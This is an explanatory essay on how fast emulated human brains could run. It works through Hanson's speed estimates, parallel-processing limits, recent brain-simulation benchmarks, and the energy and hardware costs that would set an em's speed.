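# How Fast Digital Minds Would Run, and What Sets Their Speed

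## What it means for a digital mind to run fast or slow

A digital mind is a mind that runs on a computer. Most writing about the speed of such minds concerns one kind, the emulation, or "em". Making one would mean scanning a particular human brain in enough detail to record its cells and their connections, then building and running a computer model that passes signals along the same connections by the same rules. A good enough copy would have the person's memories, skills and temperament, and could hold a conversation or do a job. Unlike the person, it could think at the speed of the original brain, a thousand times faster, or a thousand times slower, depending on its hardware.

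### What an emulation is, and how near anyone is to making one

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) calls a model a "simulation" if it gives the same outputs as its target by any means, and an "emulation" if it does so by reproducing the target's internal causal process at some chosen level of biological detail. Its example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could catch the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably invent an answer. An emulation would retrieve the memory, or report that it had none.

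An emulation passes through the same sequence of internal states as the brain it copies, so its speed can be measured by how long it takes to do one second's worth of the brain's thinking. This measure doesn't work for a program that reaches the same answer in a different way, because it doesn't pass through that sequence.

Nobody has emulated a human brain, or even a mouse's. The best results come from very small animals. Models of the roundworm *C. elegans* reproduce some of its basic behaviour in a simulated body, and models built on the wiring diagram of the adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, have correctly predicted how circuits for feeding and grooming respond. The largest piece of mouse brain that anyone has densely reconstructed is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex. The largest human piece is about the same size, and researchers had fully checked only 104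 of its neurons. Researchers have run models approaching the scale of a human brain on supercomputers, but these used simplified neurons and were meant to test whether the machines could handle the load. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation.

*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), the short version of the same report, says that brain emulation mainly lacks experimental data. Without that data, even a free and infinitely fast computer could not run a human mind. Claims about how fast emulated people would live are therefore inferences from physics, computing and economics, and nobody can yet check them against an actual emulation.

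### Subjective time and clock time

Chemistry and anatomy fix the speed of a living brain. Its fibres carry signals at speeds between 0.5 and 120 metres per second, and its cells need a few thousandths of a second to charge, fire and recover.

A computer model of a brain holds a set of numbers that describe the state of every neuron at one moment. The program uses them to calculate the state a short step later (say a millisecond), stores the result, and repeats. A thousand of these steps simulate one second of the brain's life, but the computer may take more or less than a second to run them. If it takes one second, the emulation runs at human speed. If it takes a millisecond, the emulation runs a thousand times faster than a human, and if it takes about 17 minutes, roughly a thousand times slower.

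Whether a digital mind runs fast or slow, the computer takes the same steps in the same order, so nothing inside the emulated brain differs. If everything in its virtual room, including the clocks, ran at the same pace as the mind, it couldn't tell how fast it was running. It would have to observe something outside, such as a human visitor, who would seem almost motionless to a fast mind.

So there are two times to keep apart. Subjective time is time measured by the mind's own processing. Clock time is what an ordinary clock outside the mind measures. The speed factor, *s*, is the ratio between them:

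*s* = subjective time ÷ clock time

An ordinary human has *s* = 1. In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson calls an emulation with *s* = 1,000 a kilo-em and one with *s* = 1/1,000 a milli-em.

A kilo-em that starts work at a subjective age of 25 and retires at 65 has a career of 40 subjective years. Because it runs 1,000 times as fast as a human, that career takes 0.04 clock years, or about 15 days. A human colleague who started on the same day might still be learning the job when the kilo-em retires. If the human takes a minute to answer a question, the kilo-em waits nearly 17 subjective hours.

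| Speed factor | How long one clock day lasts for the mind | How long a 40-year career takes by the clock |
|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000 | 86 seconds | 40,000 years |
| 1 | 1 day | 40 years |
| 1,000 | 2.7 years | 15 days |
| 1,000,000 | 2,700 years | 21 minutes |

A digital mind's speed can change over its life. Hanson expects ems to change speed by moving to different hardware, and a computer can also pause a program, which makes *s* zero until it resumes. When the speed varies, total subjective time is the sum of the subjective time in each period. An em that works for eight clock hours at *s* = 1,000 and then pauses for sixteen lives 8,000 subjective hours, or about eleven months, in one day. Its average speed factor over that day is about 333.

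For an emulation, a subjective second is the amount of processing that the original brain does in one second. A digital mind that was not copied from a brain has no original to measure against. One could compare how long it takes to do some piece of reasoning with how long a human takes, but arithmetic and conversation would give very different ratios, and it is not obvious which should count as the mind's speed. Defining subjective time this way also leaves open whether a subjective hour matters as much morally as an hour of clock time.

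### Frequency, output and intelligence

A simple way to estimate a digital mind's speed is from the frequency of its processor, the number of cycles the chip completes each second. Keith Henson (2012) made a rough estimate this way in *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space*. From human reaction times, he gave the brain an equivalent frequency of about 200 cycles per second. Chips that run at 200 million cycles per second are ordinary, so he concluded that a brain on moderately fast hardware could run a million times faster.

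That is a fair first guess at what electronics might permit, but frequency alone is a poor guide to an emulation's speed. Suppose a chip completes a billion cycles a second and can update one neuron per cycle, which is a generous assumption. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so the chip needs 86 seconds to update the whole brain by one step. If each step represents a millisecond, the emulation runs through about one subjective second per day of clock time, and *s* is about 1/86,000.

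If every neuron has its own processor, running at the same frequency as before, and we ignore the time the processors spend passing signals to one another, each step takes a billionth of a second and *s* is a million. The speed factor has risen by nearly eleven orders of magnitude without any change in frequency. Hanson explained in an interview on the podcast The Jim Rutt Show that an emulated brain is a very parallel process, so more processors make the same mind run faster, and whoever wants the extra speed pays for them.

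Extra processors could also run more minds. One em at *s* = 1,000 does a thousand subjective hours of thinking in a clock hour, and so do a thousand copies of it at *s* = 1 between them. If the cost of running a mind is nearly proportional to its speed, as Hanson argues, the two arrangements cost about the same. The difference is that the single em does those hours of thinking one after another, while the copies do them in parallel.

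If a mathematical proof takes a thousand hours at normal speed and every step depends on the one before, an em running a thousand times faster finishes it in an hour. A thousand copies running at normal speed would still need about a thousand hours, or nearly six weeks without a break, because they could do little to divide the work. If the job is instead to read a thousand insurance claims at an hour apiece, both arrangements finish within an hour. The copies may well do it better, since each has experienced only one hour of work, while the fast em has experienced nearly six weeks. But the fast em has read all the claims, so it might notice a pattern across them, such as forty claims in the same handwriting.

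*New report: Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, an outline of a longer work on the growth of machine intelligence, draws the same distinction between serial depth and parallelism. It also questions how well parallel minds combine their efforts, citing the chess match that Garry Kasparov won against "The World", a large crowd of players who chose their moves by vote. The match suggests that equal hours of thinking need not produce equal results, but one game is weak evidence, and a crowd of strangers is a poor stand-in for copies of one person who share all their habits of thought.

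Running faster does not make a mind cleverer. An emulation's knowledge and talents stay the same, and it has the same thoughts sooner. If the original person could not have solved a problem in 40 years of trying, a kilo-em, which runs 1,000 times as fast, will fail to solve it in 15 days. An outsider may find it hard to tell speed from cleverness, because people judge intelligence partly by how quickly someone responds. A kilo-em that replies after one second will seem brilliant, because it has had almost 17 subjective minutes to look things up and try out phrasings. Henson counts fast thinking as one aspect of being smart, and he may be right when the aim is to impress a rival, but it does not follow that a faster mind could grasp anything that was beyond it at a slower pace.

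Speed is therefore worth paying for only when a long chain of thought has to finish soon, or when one mind has to keep track of all the work that would otherwise be divided among several. A buyer who just wants more thinking done can run more copies, and one who wants better thinking needs a better mind.

### The question, and where it comes from

Henson came to the subject from the space movement. He had doubts about science-fiction schemes for surrounding a star with computers. His April 2012 essay argued that competition would push uploaded people to run as fast as they could, and that at such speeds the wait for a reply would feel long even over short distances. He was still referring people to the essay in *Upload/Download* (2024), a message to a mailing list.

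Hanson criticized the first half of that argument on his blog, then proposed an alternative in *Fast Em Bosses*, which treats speed as something people buy. Hardware, energy and cooling determine what each speed costs, the work to be done determines what each speed is worth, and ems run at the speed where the two meet. *The Age of Em* (2016, revised and expanded in 2018) included this idea in a book-length account of a society of emulations.

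How widely Hanson's conclusions about speed apply depends partly on his assumption that people will be able to copy brains well before they understand them, so nobody will be able to usefully redesign an em beyond a limited set of tweaks. Speed and the number of copies would then be among the few things about a mind that anyone could adjust, which is partly why the book gives them so much attention.

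He also supposed that ems would arrive while other kinds of artificial intelligence were still less than halfway to human ability. That now looks unlikely, since AI systems not based on brain scans already do a good deal of skilled work, while emulation has got only as far as the fly. The arguments about hardware, cost and signal delay don't depend on this forecast, but those about what employers would pay for an em's time are more vulnerable if it is wrong, because they require demand for em labour.

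For a given mind, the available hardware sets a maximum value of *s*, and somebody then picks a value at or below it. The question is how far below the maximum that value would be, and what would keep it there. In *Fast Em Bosses*, Hanson guesses that the maximum might be as high as a billion, and that cost would stay roughly proportional to speed up to perhaps a million, but he expects the typical em to run at about a thousand. On those figures, the usual speed would be a millionth of what the hardware could reach regardless of cost. Henson expected the gap to close. The answer need not be one number, since different minds might settle at different speeds, and the same mind might work at one speed and rest at another.

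Several parties might choose a digital mind's speed. The mind itself might choose. Hanson imagines ems with visible controls for their own speed, like a volume setting, and a retired em with small savings could slow down to make the money last more calendar years. An employer might choose, or an owner where the law allowed owning ems, and either would look first at deadlines and wages. Whoever rents out the hardware decides which speeds to offer and at what price, and could ration fast machines when they were scarce. Legislators could set a minimum or maximum speed, or tie rights to speed, as in the speed-weighted voting that Hanson considers for ems.

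These parties would often want different speeds. An employer with an urgent project might pay to have 40 years of an em's work done in 15 days. An em with human children might not want this, because its children would be only about two weeks older when it retired.

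## How fast hardware could run a mind

The cost of running an em can stay nearly proportional to its speed up to a point. Beyond that, each further gain in speed costs more than the last. Hanson calls the highest speed up to that point the "top cheap speed". In *Scales*, a chapter of *The Age of Em*, he argues that it could be a million or more times human speed if energy and cooling are cheap enough. He bases this on a comparison of how fast neurons and electronics send signals and react.

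### A million times faster than life

Signals on a circuit board travel at about half the speed of light, or 150 million metres per second. That is 1.25 million times faster than the quickest nerve fibres, at 120 metres per second, and 300 million times faster than the slowest, at 0.5 metres per second. If signal delay were the only limit, and the machine were the size of a brain, these ratios would be estimates of how many times faster than a brain it could run. The lower estimate is safer, because even the brain's fastest signals have to arrive on time in the emulation. If the computer filled a room 15 metres across, about a hundred times the width of a brain, signals would have farther to travel and the lower estimate would fall to 12,500.

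As for reacting, a neuron usually takes at least 20 milliseconds to respond to its inputs. The fastest circuits that Hanson cites switch in 1.5 picoseconds (trillionths of a second), more than ten billion times faster. But a computer needs many cycles to work out whether a neuron fires, so

*s* = 20 milliseconds ÷ (number of cycles × time per cycle)

Hanson supposes that 10,000 cycles might be enough. At 1.5 picoseconds each, they would take 15 nanoseconds (billionths of a second), which would make *s* about 1.3 million.

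The figure of 10,000 cycles is the weakest number here. The speeds and reaction times are measurements, but Hanson supposes this figure because quite complex parallel programs can run in that many cycles. During those cycles, the hardware has to update the neuron, collect signals from thousands of other neurons, and pass the neuron's own signal on to thousands more. The 1.5 picoseconds is also optimistic, since it is the time one switch takes. A processor's cycle has to be long enough for a signal to get through a chain of switches, and on real chips it is hundreds of times longer than 1.5 picoseconds.

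*Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) reports a record-speed simulation of the neurons under one square millimetre of cortex. The model has about 77,000 neurons and 300 million synapses, the connections between them, and it ran 22.7 times faster than real time on four commercial AI chips. These chips complete 1.85 billion cycles a second, so 20 milliseconds of brain time took about 1.6 million cycles, or 160 times Hanson's figure of 10,000. The simulation advances in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, each of which took about 8,000 cycles. Hanson's figure is therefore close to the count for one step, but 20 milliseconds contains 200 steps.

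| Cycles per 20 ms of brain time | Speed factor if a cycle takes 1.5 picoseconds | Speed factor if a cycle takes 540 picoseconds, as on these chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.3 million | 3,700 |
| 1.6 million | 8,000 | 23 |

With the worse cycle count, even the fastest circuits give a speed factor of about 8,000. A mind running at that speed could still fit a 40-year career into two days, but the factor is less than a hundredth of Hanson's estimate.

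The true figure could be higher or lower. The neurons in this model are about as simple as model neurons get. Each adds up its inputs and fires when the total crosses a threshold. A faithful emulation might need much more detail, and so more cycles. But the chips were not designed for brains, and updating the neurons took the smallest share of the time. Most of the time was spent collecting, sending and delivering spikes, the brief pulses neurons use to signal to one another.

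### The part of the work that cannot be shared

Suppose a computer has to add 1,024 numbers. One processor needs 1,023 additions, one after another. With 512 processors, each can add one pair of numbers, then half of them can add pairs of the results, and so on, until the total is ready after ten rounds. The number of additions is the same, but the longest chain of additions that depend on one another is only ten. This chain is the critical path, and no number of processors can finish the job in less time than it takes. *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (Sandberg, 2018) contrasts adding numbers with calculating how three bodies move under one another's gravity, where each position depends on the one before, so extra processors help little.

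Simulating a brain involves both kinds of work. Processors can update all the neurons at once within a step, but the steps must run in order, because what a neuron does next depends on the spikes it has just received. With steps of 0.1 milliseconds, one subjective second takes 10,000 steps, and the speed factor is 0.1 milliseconds divided by the time the machine needs for each step. To run an em at *s* = 1,000, the machine must finish each step in 0.1 microseconds. At *s* = 1,000,000, it has 0.1 nanoseconds, which is less than one cycle of the chips that set the record.

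Even within a step, some of the work can't be split among processors. Suppose one processor takes 1,000 microseconds to complete a step, and 990 of those are spent on work that could be split. The remaining 10 might be spent checking that every spike has arrived. With *n* processors, the step takes 10 + 990/*n* microseconds.

| Processors | Microseconds per step | Times faster than one processor |
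|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1 |
| 10 | 109 | 9.2 |
| 100 | 19.9 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 11.0 | 91 |
| 10,000 | 10.1 | 99 |

This is Amdahl's law. If a fraction *p* of the work can be shared, *n* processors speed up the job by a factor of 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*n*), which can never exceed 1 ÷ (1 − *p*), or 100 in this example. Ten processors are almost ten times as fast as one, so cost is still nearly proportional to speed. With a hundred, each subjective hour costs twice as much as with one. The top cheap speed is therefore reached with around ten processors, although the machine can go ten times faster at a higher cost per subjective hour.

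The right-hand column shows speedup, not the speed factor. In *Constructive community race*, a review of the competition to simulate this same patch of cortex quickly, Senk, Kurth and colleagues (2025) warn against confusing the two. In the example, one processor takes ten times as long as real time to simulate each step, so the speed factor *s* starts at 1/10, and a hundredfold speedup raises it only to 10.

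Work that can't be divided among processors can realistically take ten microseconds per step. GeNN, a popular simulator that runs on graphics processors (GPUs), has to launch four separate programs on the chip in every step, and each launch takes at least 2.5 microseconds. According to Senk and colleagues, that delay alone limits GeNN to about ten times biological speed.

### One faster mind, or more minds

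People who discuss emulation online disagree about how soon this limit would matter. Optimists point out that a large data centre has about 100,000 processors while a brain has nearly 100 billion neurons, so there would be enough work to divide among more processors for a long time. One optimist proposed dividing the brain into a million small cubes and simulating each on its own machine, which would exchange signals only with the machines simulating the six neighbouring cubes. This optimist guessed that the brain might then run 500,000 times faster. If so, a data centre would hold a few very fast ems, since its owner could keep using more hardware to speed up each one.

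The sceptics reply that communication between neurons is a serial bottleneck. Giving each parameter of a 175-billion-parameter language model its own processor would not make the model run 175 billion times faster, because the processors would spend nearly all their time waiting for data from one another. They argue that a simulated brain would reach the same limit at about one processor per neuron, after which more hardware could run more brains but not run one faster. They add that if large parts of a brain could work with little input from the rest, those parts would in effect be separate brains.

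Another participant illustrated this with invented numbers. Suppose that running a brain at human speed takes 10 units of calculation and 1 unit of data traffic per second. Each processor can do 10 units of calculation per second, and all the processors share a data supply that can deliver 10 units per second. Two processors can run the brain at double speed, but each needs all of the brain's data in half the time, so traffic rises to 4 units per second. Traffic would be 9 units at triple speed and 16 at four times human speed, which is more than the supply can deliver, so extra processors stop helping at a little over three times human speed.

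The optimist's cubes reduce this problem but don't remove it. Signals in the brain travel slowly and have to pass through neighbouring cubes to reach distant ones, so each machine needs data only from its neighbours. But the amount of calculation in a cube depends on its volume, while the amount of traffic depends on its surface area. If one cube is cut into 1,000 smaller ones, each has a thousandth of the neurons but a hundredth of the surface area. If the brain then runs 1,000 times faster, each machine does the same amount of calculation per second as before but handles ten times the traffic.

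The optimist partly conceded after learning that manufacturers already build racks of chips containing 100 million artificial neurons, which suggests that the first emulations might start out close to the limit. Another suggestion was that fast ems would soon learn to enlarge their own brains and so use the extra processors. This contradicts Hanson's assumption that nobody will be able to redesign an em in any major way.

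Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, ran a model with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on LineShine, a Chinese supercomputer. Going from 4,608 of its nodes (separate computers joined by a network) to 18,432 gave them 94% of the ideal fourfold gain in speed, which supports the optimists. But they also ran a model of half a brain, which scaled well only up to 9,216 nodes. Doubling the nodes again made it only about one and a half times as fast, because the program could no longer fit all its communication into the time it spent calculating.

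In the half-brain runs, scaling began to break down somewhere between 7,700 and 3,800 neurons per processor core. The whole-brain run never went below 7,700, so doubling the cores again would probably have caused the same problem. In the much smaller model of Schöfmann and colleagues, going from four chips to eight cut the speed from 22.7 times real time to 15.6 at best. On these machines, adding processors stops helping well before there is one for every neuron. Better networks between processors would raise that limit, but today it is reached with fewer processors than even the sceptics suggested.

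### Memory and messages

Much of the difficulty is in fetching data. When a neuron fires, the computer has to look up several thousand synapses and add a small number to each target neuron. The targets are scattered through memory, and a core can add two numbers much faster than it can fetch them from a separate memory chip. According to Schöfmann and colleagues, the cores in ordinary computers spend most of a simulation waiting for data. The team used chips that have fast memory right next to each core, but the amount of this memory is limited, so their 77,000 neurons needed at least four chips. At that density, a human brain would need about 4.5 million chips.

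CerebroSim saves memory in a way that an emulation of a particular person could not. The program draws its synapses at random from statistical distributions and doesn't change them through learning, so it can regenerate them when needed instead of storing them. In tests on a small part of the brain, this and a more compact index cut memory use to 22% of its previous level. A person's synapses hold that person's memories, so an emulation would have to store them and change them as it learned.

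Messages between chips also limit speed. A neuron can't safely begin a new step until every spike sent to it in the last one has arrived, so the slowest processor delays all the others. The messages are also small. Network links work efficiently only with packets of several thousand bytes, but messages in CerebroSim average 357 bytes, which would use about 4% of a link's capacity.

Messages also take time to arrive. A simulation running at 100 times biological speed has one microsecond for each step. Senk and colleagues note that sending a message takes about half a microsecond over a modern supercomputer network and five microseconds over an older one. A single hop on LineShine takes 1.07 microseconds. A signal at half the speed of light would travel 160 metres in that time, so much of the delay probably comes from the equipment at each end rather than the distance. Hanson's comparison of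 wires with nerve fibres leaves out this delay.

Programmers can hide some of the communication time because signals in real brains travel slowly. In CerebroSim, a spike takes 76 steps on average to reach its target, so the computer can send the message early and keep calculating in the meantime. This is a large part of why the program scales well. However, some spikes are due after a single step and must be sent immediately. *OACM* (Feng, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) lets processors run several steps ahead without waiting for one another, then corrects the affected neurons when a spike arrives late. Together with faster messaging, this made a model of a marmoset's brain run up to 1.4 times faster.

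### How fast simulations run now

The largest simulations are slower than life.

| Model | Neurons | Synapses | Speed compared with life |
|---|---|---|---|
| One square millimetre of cortex, on 4 AI chips (2026) | 77,000 | 300 million | 22.7 times faster |
| 32 visual areas of a macaque, on 32 GPUs (2025) | 4.1 million | 24 billion | 15 times slower |
| Whole mouse cortex, on the supercomputer Fugaku (2025) | nearly 10 million | 26 billion | up to 32 times slower |
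| Digital Brain, at human scale, on 14,012 GPUs (2024) | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | about 120 times slower |

CerebroSim is larger than any of these, but Feng and colleagues report only how its speed changes with the number of nodes, not how that speed compares with real time.

The rows are not directly comparable, because the models differ in detail as well as in size. *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025) describes the macaque model, which treats each neuron as a single point and includes only a one-square-millimetre patch of each visual area. The mouse model divides every neuron into hundreds of compartments. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute, who helped to build it, told GeekWire that simulations this detailed often run thousands of times slower than real time, even when they are much smaller. The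 Digital Brain reaches its size partly by not storing its synapses individually.

All these models reproduce the statistics of brain tissue, not the wiring of an individual brain. Arkhipov stressed that the mouse result shows what is technically feasible, not that the model is complete or accurate. The mouse model can't rewire itself and doesn't simulate the chemicals that adjust how neurons respond. Adding these features would slow it down on the same machine.

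When researchers introduced the model of a square millimetre of cortex in 2014, one second of its activity took several minutes to simulate. By 2023 a purpose-built system ran it 20 times faster than real time, and the 2026 record is about 10% faster still. Senk and colleagues think specialised digital hardware could plausibly reach 100 times real time, but they doubt that ordinary processors and GPUs would reach even 10 times without much better algorithms. Analogue chips that imitate neurons directly are far faster, but they hold only small networks and are harder to adapt.

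So a kilo-em (*s* = 1,000) would need a machine about 120,000 times faster than the one that ran the Digital Brain, even if such simple neurons were good enough.

### The physical limits

Physics allows computers to be much faster than they are today. Sandberg cites a limit of 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second for a one-kilogram, one-litre computer. That is more than thirty orders of magnitude above the rate LineShine sustained while running CerebroSim, but the matter in such a computer would resemble a black hole or a small piece of the Big Bang. Ordinary matter is limited to about 10^15 changes of state per second, because faster changes involve enough energy to break chemical bonds. Sandberg puts current computers about five orders of magnitude below this limit. The 1.5-picosecond switch in Hanson's estimate is about 1,500 times slower than the limit.

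Communication speed has far less room to improve, since signals already travel at a large fraction of the speed of light. Light covers about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond and 300 nanometres in a femtosecond (a millionth of a nanosecond), so parts that need to exchange signals within one very short cycle have to be close together. Light is 2.5 million times faster than the quickest nerve fibres. A computer with the size and layout of a brain therefore could not run much more than 2.5 million times faster than a biological brain, however fast its switches were. That is only twice the figure Hanson gets from ordinary circuit boards. A faster mind would need a machine smaller than a brain, which would have to shed its heat through a smaller surface.

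## What speed costs, and which speed is cheapest

Hanson bases his argument about em speeds on a cost curve with three parts. In the long middle part, cost is nearly proportional to speed. He estimates in the book that this range runs from at least a million times slower than human speed to at least a million times faster. Closer to the hardware's maximum speed, each extra 1% of speed adds more than 1% to the cost. Very slow ems also cost more relative to their speed, as he notes on his blog Overcoming Bias, because a computer has to store an em's mental state no matter how little the em thinks.

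### A formula for the cost of thinking

A simple formula can represent all three parts. Suppose that running a mind at speed factor *s* for one clock hour costs

*m* + *ps* + *ks*²

Here *m* is the cost of keeping the mind's state in memory for an hour, which is the same at every speed. The processing in one subjective hour costs *p*. The last term is the premium for very high speeds, and *k* sets how soon it begins to matter. The mind lives *s* subjective hours in that clock hour, so each of them costs

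*m*/*s* + *p* + *ks*

Slowing the mind down raises the first term, because fewer subjective hours share the memory charge. Speeding it up raises the last. The total is lowest where a small increase in speed would save exactly as much on memory as it added to the premium, which happens when *m*/*s*² = *k*. The cost-minimising speed is therefore

*s* = √(*m*/*k*)

Take *m* = 0.01, *p* = 1 and *k* = 0.00000001. These numbers are arbitrary, and they make the cheapest speed √1,000,000, or 1,000.

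| Speed factor | Memory | Processing | Premium | Cost of one subjective hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 1 | almost 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 1 | almost 0 | 1.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.00001 | 1 | 0.00001 | 1.00002 |
| 1,000,000 | almost 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 1.01 |
| 1,000,000,000 | almost 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 |

Running a mind at human speed or a million times faster costs only 1% more per subjective hour than running it at the cheapest speed. An employer will choose a speed faster than the cheapest if finishing a project early is worth even 2% of the labour bill. Cost rules out extreme speeds, but it varies so little between them that the choice there depends on what people want the mind to do.

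The formula understates the cost of the fastest minds. With a squared term, an extra 1% of speed never adds more than 2% to the cost, whereas Hanson's premium approaches infinity at some maximum speed. If that maximum were a billion, the figure in the last row of the table would be far above 11.

The memory charge also makes a few fast minds slightly cheaper than many slow ones. A firm that needs 256 subjective hours of work every clock hour could run 256 ems at human speed or 16 ems at 16 times human speed. Processing costs 256 either way, but the larger group needs 16 times as much memory. On the numbers above, the total is about 258.6 for the large group and 256.2 for the small one. This saving of about 1% would matter less than a slight difference in how well the two groups do the job.

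### Why faster chips run hotter

A chip computes by charging and discharging tiny switches and wires. Each time ordinary logic overwrites a signal with the next one, it turns roughly all of the old signal's energy into heat, according to Michael Frank's *Introduction to Reversible Computing*. Doing this twice as often at the same voltage doubles the heat per second but doesn't change the heat per operation.

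Switches usually need a higher voltage to work faster, and the energy of a signal grows with the square of the voltage. Suppose an engineer raises both frequency and voltage by 20%. Each operation uses 44% more energy, and the chip does 20% more operations every second, so it gives off about 73% more heat. If the cooling system can't remove that heat, the chip has to slow down.

An em that speeds up by adding processors uses about the same energy for each subjective hour. Once extra processors stop helping, it can go faster only by raising the frequency, and each subjective hour then costs much more. A thousandfold speedup would cost far more than a thousand times as much if all of it came from raising the frequency.

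Energy is still a small part of what computing costs. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) assumes a rent of $2 an hour for an H100, a processor that many AI companies use. The chip draws up to 700 watts, so at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour its electricity costs at most 7 cents an hour, less than 4% of the rent. Cooling adds to this, but an owner who ran the chip at half speed to save power would lose much more in unused hardware than they saved. At these prices, it makes sense to run a chip nearly as fast as its cooling allows.

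An em might exceed that speed briefly. Hanson suggests that such bursts could be cheap if the hardware can absorb a lot of heat and release it later. For a longer change of speed, an em might move to different hardware, but the move itself could be expensive.

### Computers that save energy by running slowly

Ordinary logic wastes energy partly because it discards information. An AND gate, for example, takes two inputs and gives a 1 only if both are 1. If it gives a 0, any of three input pairs could have produced it, and the output doesn't show which one did. Thermodynamics sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit, about 3 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature. In his 2013 post *Slowing Computer Gains*, Hanson expected the energy used per gate operation to fall to this minimum around 2035. After that, he argued, computers could save more energy only by erasing fewer bits.

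A reversible computer avoids erasing bits by keeping enough information to work out each step's input from its output. This extra information would soon fill its memory, but a method that Hanson credits to Charles Bennett clears it by running the intermediate steps backwards. The program still finishes in the same time. The extra processors and memory it needs grow only with the logarithm of its running time, so making a program run a thousand times longer adds only a fixed amount of overhead. Ems that exchanged messages would have to coordinate to reverse those messages too.

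Reversible logic saves energy only when its gates change slowly, because a wire heats up more when its voltage changes faster. Quanta Magazine (2025) reports that Hannah Earley has calculated exactly how heat and speed are related in a reversible computer. Hanson uses a simple version of the relation, in which a gate that runs half as fast wastes half as much energy per operation. It also does half as many operations per hour, so it wastes a quarter as much energy per hour.

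This gives reversible hardware a cheapest frequency, which Hanson derives in *A Future Of Pipes*, another 2013 post. Let *h* be the hourly rent of a processor and *f* its frequency. Energy and cooling cost *ef*² per hour, where *e* depends on the price of power and on the design of the gates. In a suitable unit, the processor does *f* operations an hour, so each one costs

*h*/*f* + *ef*

The first term falls with frequency and the second rises. Their sum is lowest when the two are equal, at *f* = √(*h*/*e*), so half of the budget goes to hardware and half to energy and cooling. Hanson's book applies this to ems, which would spend about as much on renting their hardware as on powering and cooling it.

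The cheapest frequency can be far below the highest one. Suppose that at full frequency, energy and cooling cost 10,000 times as much as rent.

| Frequency, compared with the maximum | Rent per operation | Energy and cooling per operation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 1 | 10,000 | 10,001 |
| 1/10 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,010 |
| 1/100 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| 1/1,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 1,010 |

At a hundredth of full frequency, each operation costs a fiftieth as much as at full frequency.

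The mind doesn't have to slow down by the same factor. Its owner could spread the work over a hundred times as many processors, and Quanta Magazine reports that the energy saved by slowing reversible chips outweighs the disadvantage of needing more of them. Cooler chips might also fit more closely together. But if the brain model already uses as many processors as can usefully share the work, adding more won't help, and the mind will run at a hundredth of its maximum speed.

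Hanson's hardware estimate in *Scales*, a speed factor of about 1.3 million, assumes cheap energy and cooling. Nobody knows how much dropping that assumption would lower the estimate, but a hundredfold cut, chosen here only as an illustration, would bring it down to 13,000. The same cut would lower the estimate based on Schöfmann and colleagues' cycle count from about 8,000 to 80. Hanson expects the typical em to be a kilo-em, which runs at about 1,000 times human speed. That speed would be well within the cheap range under the first estimate and far above it under the second.

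Cheaper hardware would lower the cheapest frequency further. If processor rents fell by a factor of 100 while energy prices stayed the same, the cheapest frequency would fall by a factor of 10, and so would the cost per operation. Hanson likewise predicted that part of each improvement in hardware would go into running gates more slowly and the rest into more operations. Better hardware might therefore make minds cheaper without making them much faster.

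An em on reversible hardware could still vary its speed for a while at a moderate cost. Suppose it normally pays 1 unit an hour for rent and 1 for energy and cooling. If it doubles its frequency, energy and cooling rise to 4 units and the total to 5. It also thinks twice as much, so each subjective hour costs 2.5 units instead of 2, or 25% more. Halving the frequency adds the same 25%, because the em still pays full rent while thinking half as much. At ten times the normal frequency, a subjective hour costs about five times as much.

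This calculation assumes that energy and cooling don't become more expensive as people pack more hardware into one place. Hanson argues that repeatedly branching pipes can bring cool fluid to every part of a city, even though a city's volume grows faster than the surface through which it can shed heat. Each doubling of the city's volume, he says, requires only the same additional fraction of space for pipes. He expects pipes to fill about half the volume of a city crammed with computers. If he is right, ems in large cities wouldn't have to run much more slowly to stay cool.

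### The slowest speed worth paying for

An em that wanted to save money could run very slowly, as some might in retirement. *Time flies when robots rule the earth* (Grace, 2015) describes how Hanson estimated the speed below which slowing down would no longer be worthwhile. An em running twice as fast needs about twice as much computing but the same amount of memory. Halving the speed therefore nearly halves the total cost when computing is most of it, but slowing down further saves almost nothing once memory is most of it.

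The slowest sensible speed is therefore about where the two costs are equal. In the formula above, *m*/*s* = *p* when *s* = *m*/*p*, or 0.01 with the numbers used there. At that speed, the mind costs 0.02 per clock hour. Running it ten times slower cuts this to 0.011, and slowing it by another factor of ten only cuts it to 0.0101.

Hanson put the slowest sensible speed between 10^-14 and 10^-6 of human speed, with a middle estimate of 10^-10. He used figures for the brain's memory and computing from AI Impacts, the research group for which Grace was writing. An em that had run at the middle speed since the beginning of the universe would have experienced a little over a year, and one at the lowest speed about an hour. Grace gives a thousand years for the highest speed, but it works out to nearly 14,000.

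The estimate assumes that the ratio of memory prices to computing prices stays roughly constant, but it can be redone with recent prices. A brain model with 100 trillion synapses needs 100 terabytes if each synapse takes one byte. OpenAI's *Pricing* page lists file storage for its search tool at 10 cents per gigabyte per day. At that rate, storing the model would cost about $420 an hour. That is a retail price for a convenient service, and an em could use bare hard disks instead. If these cost $20 per terabyte and last five years, storage would cost about 5 cents an hour.

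The computing cost is much less certain. If each synapse receives one spike a second and each spike takes ten calculations, simulating the brain takes 10^15 calculations per second. One H100, at $2 an hour, can do about that many at its peak. If the program instead has to update every synapse 10,000 times a second, it needs 10^18 calculations per second, or 1,000 H100s. Existing software is far less efficient than these estimates assume. The Digital Brain ran about 120 times slower than real time on 14,012 GPUs. At $2 an hour for each GPU, a subjective hour would cost about $3.4 million.

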